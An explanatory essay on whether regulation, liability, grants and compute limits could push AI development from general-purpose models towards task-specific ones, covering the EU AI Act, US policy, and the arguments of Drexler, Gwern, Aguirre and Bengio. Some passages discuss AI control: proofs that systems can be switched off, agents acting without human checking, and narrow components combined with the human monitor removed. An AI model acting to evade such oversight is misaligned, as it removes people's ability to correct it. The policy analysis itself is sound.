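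Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can buy, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets Anthropic serve a security company that finds Fable too cautious without training a second model.

Mythos's buyers have specialised needs, but the general model already has the ability they want. They lack permission to use it, so their demand for Mythos is not evidence of demand for specialised AI. The pair also shows a drawback of generality that a model for sorting email doesn't have. A developer that teaches one model to find security flaws has to control who can use that skill, including among millions of customers who never asked for it.

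### Does buying skills one by one show that generality is weak?

In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the sceptical argument that developers were paying for models to practise using web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. An office worker who moves to a new company learns its software and habits without anyone building a simulator first. On this view, a general model is a large collection of narrow skills, and it will fail at tasks that need skills its developer left out.

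Transfer is incomplete, as the sceptics argue. In the experiments, training on mathematics improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others, and OpenAI's agents write serving code badly despite years of training on other code. Buyers also pay $1,000 for an invoice task, which they would not do if broad training were enough.

Paying to train a model in a particular skill can make sense even if the model learns fairly well, because every copy gets the skill. If training it on new accounting software costs $5 million and 100,000 offices use the result, the cost is $50 per office, which is less than the cost of an hour or two of a bookkeeper's practice time. A developer would pay for this even if the model could eventually learn the software on its own, because all 100,000 offices would otherwise have to put up with its mistakes while it learned.

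The cost of later skills would be a better guide to whether a model is becoming more general. Suppose a developer adds 100 skills and the first costs $5 million. If the skills have nothing in common and each costs the same, the total is $500 million. If each skill makes the next one 2% cheaper, because the model has already learned to read forms, plan steps and check its work, the total is about $217 million and the hundredth skill costs less than $700,000. In that case, the developer is also getting closer to a model that can perform new skills without special training. Developers don't publish these costs, so outsiders have to look for other signs that earlier skills are making later ones cheaper.

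OpenAI designed Codex for programmers, but its use has spread to other work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. Those increases started from very small numbers, so usage within OpenAI is more informative. In January 2026, when engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. Opening files, running commands, noticing errors and trying again are useful for reviewing contracts as well as for fixing programs.

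OpenAI's staff had training sessions, unlimited use and colleagues who built the tool, and the company's models were improving over the same months. In outside organisations with reliable job titles, the average legal user produced only 1.9% of their tokens in Codex. Johnston and colleagues argue that such differences between groups with access to the same model come from the workplace, including which files the agent can reach and who reviews its work. Usage data also don't measure how well the contracts were reviewed.

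The evidence so far suggests that skills trained for one kind of computer work carry over unevenly to others, and that developers have to pay to train what doesn't carry over. In this sense, general models are less general than a capable new employee. Their developers still have an advantage when a new skill relies on language, software and common office knowledge, because their models already have most of what the skill requires. The advantage mostly disappears in weather forecasting, which relies little on any of these.

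## Whether policy could shift development towards task-specific AI

Costs and customers have pushed developers towards general-purpose models, and governments can influence both. Several researchers want governments to favour narrower systems, usually for safety reasons rather than cost.

### Drexler's forecast of many services

In 2019 it was reasonable to think that advanced AI would be specialised without government help. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected it to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so a customer with an unusual task could order a system for it. Programs that pursue goals on their own would be one product among many. Drexler thought this arrangement would be easier to control, because people could limit what each service knows and have competing services check one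 another.

Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence* a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2, when a new service usually needed a newly trained model. Today a single model can provide hundreds of services, which is the largest departure from Drexler's picture of separate systems. He did foresee that broad knowledge would improve a narrow service such as translation. His forecast has also been fairly accurate for AI research, where many coding agents speed up the work and no single program rewrites itself. His claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" has been less accurate. Customers spend heavily on agents that do both programming and office work, although people still assign most of the tasks.

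### Tools and agents

In this debate, a tool gives a person information to act on, while an agent takes the action itself. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours agents because people are slow. Suppose an insurance clerk spends 15 minutes drafting a decision and 15 minutes checking it. If AI takes over the drafting, the clerk can handle at most twice as many claims, however fast the AI becomes. An agent that needs no checking has no such limit. Gwern adds that agents learn better, since they can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next.

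Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. Checking is also worthwhile wherever a mistake would be serious, such as a wrong diagnosis.

The argument is about autonomy, which is separate from generality. A high-frequency trading program, one of Gwern's examples, acts on its own but does only one job, while the first version of ChatGPT could discuss almost anything but couldn't act. Agents could therefore outcompete tools even as task-specific agents outcompete general ones. Autonomy favours generality only when the work is varied, because an agent without human help has to do every part of it.

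### The proposal to build powerful tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* proposes giving scientists better tools rather than building artificial scientists, since the world already has human experts such as nuclear physicists. Aguirre admits that this would delay some cures, but thinks people could still build the more dangerous systems once they knew how to control them.

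In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, makes a similar argument by pointing to biotechnology, where safety standards restrict dangerous practices but let companies sell medicines. In *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests using neural networks to discover useful algorithms and then extracting them as ordinary code that a computer can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) applies the idea by basing its rules on how many of the three properties a system has.

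- AlphaFold has one, intelligence, so it would need a safety audit.
- OpenAI's o3 has two, generality and intelligence. Its developer would have to show regulators that the risk of major harm was below a set level.
- A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people could control it and switch it off. Nobody can yet provide that for a large neural network, so the rule would amount to a ban.

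By the same count, a self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is autonomous and intelligent, so it would face the same duties as o3. A developer could also comply by making a general model less autonomous instead of more specialised. The proposal would therefore do more to restrain agents than to promote task-specific AI.

The institute says that tools could deliver almost all of the benefits. That is plausible for protein prediction and cancer screening, where a task-specific system can justify its cost, but less so for the thousands of small tasks that are each worth too little to justify a dedicated system. The claim therefore depends largely on whether general models with limited autonomy could do those tasks. Another objection is that a country with strict rules would fall behind. The institute replies that an uncontrollable system would threaten its builder first, which answers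 the objection only if loss of control is fairly likely.

### How each policy changes the costs

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canada's parliament that stricter oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to create specialised ones, which most users in business, science and medicine want anyway.

Whether policy would shift development towards task-specific AI depends on which costs the rules raise. The table uses the earlier example, in which a general model costs $100 million to train and $2 per 1,000 calls to run, while a task-specific model costs $3 million to train and $0.20 per 1,000 calls to run. The policies and their sizes are invented.

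| Policy | Tasks at which one general model is cheaper to build | Calls at which a task justifies its own model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 1.67 billion |
| Duties that cost the general developer $20 million | 41 | 1.67 billion |
| Liability that costs the general developer $1 per 1,000 calls | 34 | 1.07 billion |
| A grant for half the cost of each task-specific model | 67 | 0.83 billion |

Duties such as testing and documentation impose mostly fixed costs, which a developer of general-purpose AI can spread over all its customers. Once paid, these costs don't affect whether the next task should have its own model. This weakens Bengio's argument, at least for developers with many customers.

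Liability grows with use, so it pushes the most frequent tasks towards specialised models if those models cause less harm per call. Aguirre's campaign, Keep The Future Human, calls for strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems.

Grants make specialised models cheaper without making general ones worse. Aguirre proposes public programmes for controllable AI and for scientific AI, run partly by the US Department of Energy.

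Governments are also large customers. A large public order can pay for a design that private buyers would not, as the Census Bureau's order did for UNIVAC. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that public services choose the simplest technology that can do the job. It also recommends that police forces pause operational use of general models until there is better evidence that the models are safe.

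A limit on training computation would affect general models most directly, since few task-specific systems approach it. The Future of Life Institute would ban training runs above 10^27 operations until countries agreed to lift the limit. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26, so even a run ten times as large would have been legal. A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If their efficiency keeps rising 6-fold a year, a run of 10^27 operations in two years will achieve what would take 3.6 × 10^28 today. Under Keep The Future Human's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate.

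### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" (quoted in Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*).

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission added a rough test. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for every token. PPC Land describes one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text. It used

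6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

and falls just below the threshold.

The threshold is only a guide. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a model limited to transcribing speech is exempt even if it exceeds the threshold, while a model below it can still count as general if it does many tasks well. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) notes that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

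According to the European Commission, all developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as evaluating safety and reporting incidents. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, so the rules add little to the cost of most adaptation.

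These exemptions give narrow models an advantage, as Bengio hoped. But the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where companies have long used task-specific systems. Joining Dots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* reports that the EU postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because the necessary standards weren't ready. Once the rules take effect, a narrow credit-scoring program may face stricter requirements than a general chatbot that suggests recipes.

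The Commission began enforcing the rules for general models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a full year's turnover would be about $2 billion. The evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

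The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Campaigners were urging it to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So far the Commission's questions concern how developers manage risk, which gives developers no direct reason to replace a general model with narrower ones.

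### The United States in 2026

American policy has focused on the release of the most capable models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. In October, Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

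A 30-day delay would do little to help specialised developers. At recent rates of progress, a general developer can make up a 2-fold disadvantage in training efficiency in less than five months, and the delay would add one more month. An unpredictable withdrawal of a general model could matter more to buyers than a delay, because a company that runs its own small model doesn't risk losing it suddenly.

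### Do rules change what developers build?

The closest research is theoretical. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study legal exemptions for open-source models, like those in the AI Act. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model and chooses its openness, ω, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). A regulator sets a threshold, and the generalist pays a penalty if its model is less open than that. A "specialist" then fine-tunes the model, raising its performance from α₀ to

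α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where δ determines the generalist's share of the revenue and c is the cost of running the model.

Requiring developers to open their models could lead to better specialised versions, because openness makes fine-tuning cheaper and leaves the specialist with more of the revenue. In an invented example with α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the specialist improves a half-open model by 17.5% and a fully open one by 45%. The example holds δ fixed, while Qiu and colleagues let the developer and specialist bargain over it. However, they also cite another theoretical model in which partial openness leads early specialists to invest less.

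The penalty works only if it exceeds what the generalist would lose by opening its model. The owner of a strong model can earn a lot from subscriptions, so only a larger penalty would persuade it to open the model. Qiu and colleagues find that a model's initial performance determines when raising the penalty or changing the threshold will have much effect.

Their general-purpose model already exists when the game begins, so the results concern how widely developers share general models and can't show whether regulation would stop a company from training one. The results also favour adapted models, which still depend on general pretraining.

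Compliance would have to be very expensive to stop the largest developers from making general models. A compliance team of 200 people at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, about 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. The same cost could ruin a small developer of general models. Rules with high fixed costs might therefore reduce the number of companies that make general models without reducing the use of those models.

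### Can states restrain a profitable technology?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that policy can only delay a technology with large advantages. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. If inventions follow soon after their prerequisites become available, a company that holds back mainly changes who develops the technology first.

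Like Gwern, they focus mainly on removing human labour. Their example is a humanoid robot that cleans a room without help, but the reasoning applies equally to a robot that can only clean. Even if full automation were inevitable, it would not have to come from general-purpose AI.

Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies don't always adopt the efficient solution. For example, people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. Drago also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology a state has stopped wasn't decisive. The objection is fair if they decide this only after the technology has been stopped, but Barnett and colleagues could answer it by naming the decisive technologies in advance. Kulveit adds that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating.

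The historical cases differ a great deal in how closely they resemble general-purpose AI.

**Human cloning and biological weapons**, the Future of Life Institute's examples of successful bans, are distant comparisons for AI. As Barnett and colleagues point out, cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, whereas an AI model can earn money on the day of its release. Biological weapons never had a large commercial market, and the Soviet Union secretly developed them after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

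Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it was a commercial technology and strict regulation helped bring construction in the United States almost to a halt. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead. A large email provider could similarly use its own classifier instead of general-purpose AI, but the mail-order company has no equally cheap substitute that could handle all its small, changing tasks.

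AI models that anyone can download resemble encryption software. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, but the software spread over the internet and the restrictions largely collapsed within five years. Governments would find it just as hard to recall a downloaded model. They have a better chance of controlling the training of new leading models, because training requires large numbers of advanced chips in a few data centres.

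Controls by one country can also be evaded. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad.

**Renewable energy** is the best precedent for changing a technology's direction. Drago describes how subsidies supported it until its costs fell enough for it to compete with fossil fuels. The comparison supports grants for task-specific AI more than bans on general models. But electricity from a solar panel does everything that electricity from coal does, while the buyer of a task-specific model gives up flexibility. Subsidies are therefore most likely to work where buyers don't need flexibility, as in weather forecasting.

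Industry can also influence such choices. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the electric power industry's influence on consumers, which suggests that sellers can determine which design succeeds when two are about equally good.

### General models sold as narrow products

A police force that orders a narrow tool may receive a general-purpose model packaged as a specialised product. Relins and Birks warn that a model's biases and its fluent but unreliable explanations carry over into every product built on it. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model accounts for this by disregarding how the developer markets the model. Wang and colleagues likewise count a general model as general even after fine-tuning for a single kind of prediction.

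Bengio, by contrast, told the Canadian parliament that developers can specialise a large language model until it knows only about particular questions, which makes it "much more innocuous". Which view is right depends on how the developer narrows the model. Instructing it to discuss only parking fines leaves its other abilities in place, and a determined user may reach them. Fine-tuning may remove abilities or merely hide them. A small distilled classifier that can only choose between eight folders has no other abilities to uncover. Regulators could test for leftover abilities, as they would have to for variants like Fable and Mythos that share one underlying model.

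Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools partly because building one forces developers to do safety work. They have to define a correct answer, collect labelled cases and measure the errors, and they can compare error rates between ethnic groups. A police force that uses a general model can skip all this and just write a prompt.

This is a strong argument for requiring tests but a weaker one for requiring narrow models. If a general model only sorts referrals into urgent and non-urgent, the force can test it on the same 1,000 labelled cases as a narrow one. Testing is much harder when the output is a written intelligence summary, which may omit the most important fact even if every statement in it is true. But a narrow classifier can't write a summary, so for that task the alternative to a general model is usually a person.

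Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, and relying sparingly on technical metrics such as training computation. A hiring tool can discriminate whether it runs on a small statistical model or a large language model, so it makes sense for the same rules to cover both. Regulating uses works less well against crime, because someone who uses a model to break into computers will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. The model's developer is easier to regulate in such cases.

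### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe changing a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them would still require chemicals, equipment and skill. But the program could propose them even though it was task-specific, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models would probably not cover it.

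Narrow systems have also done harm in ordinary use. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, where researchers have found bias in facial recognition and in predictions of reoffending. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe either, and compares them to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger.

People can also combine narrow systems into a general one. Drexler warned that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent. Aguirre supports combining limited components, provided that people can understand and monitor how they work together. If a company linked separate programs that make plans, write code and operate a web browser, then removed the human monitor, each program might still be classed as narrow if tested alone, so regulators would have to test the combined system. The EU's computing threshold might not cover that system,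 because it applies to each model separately.
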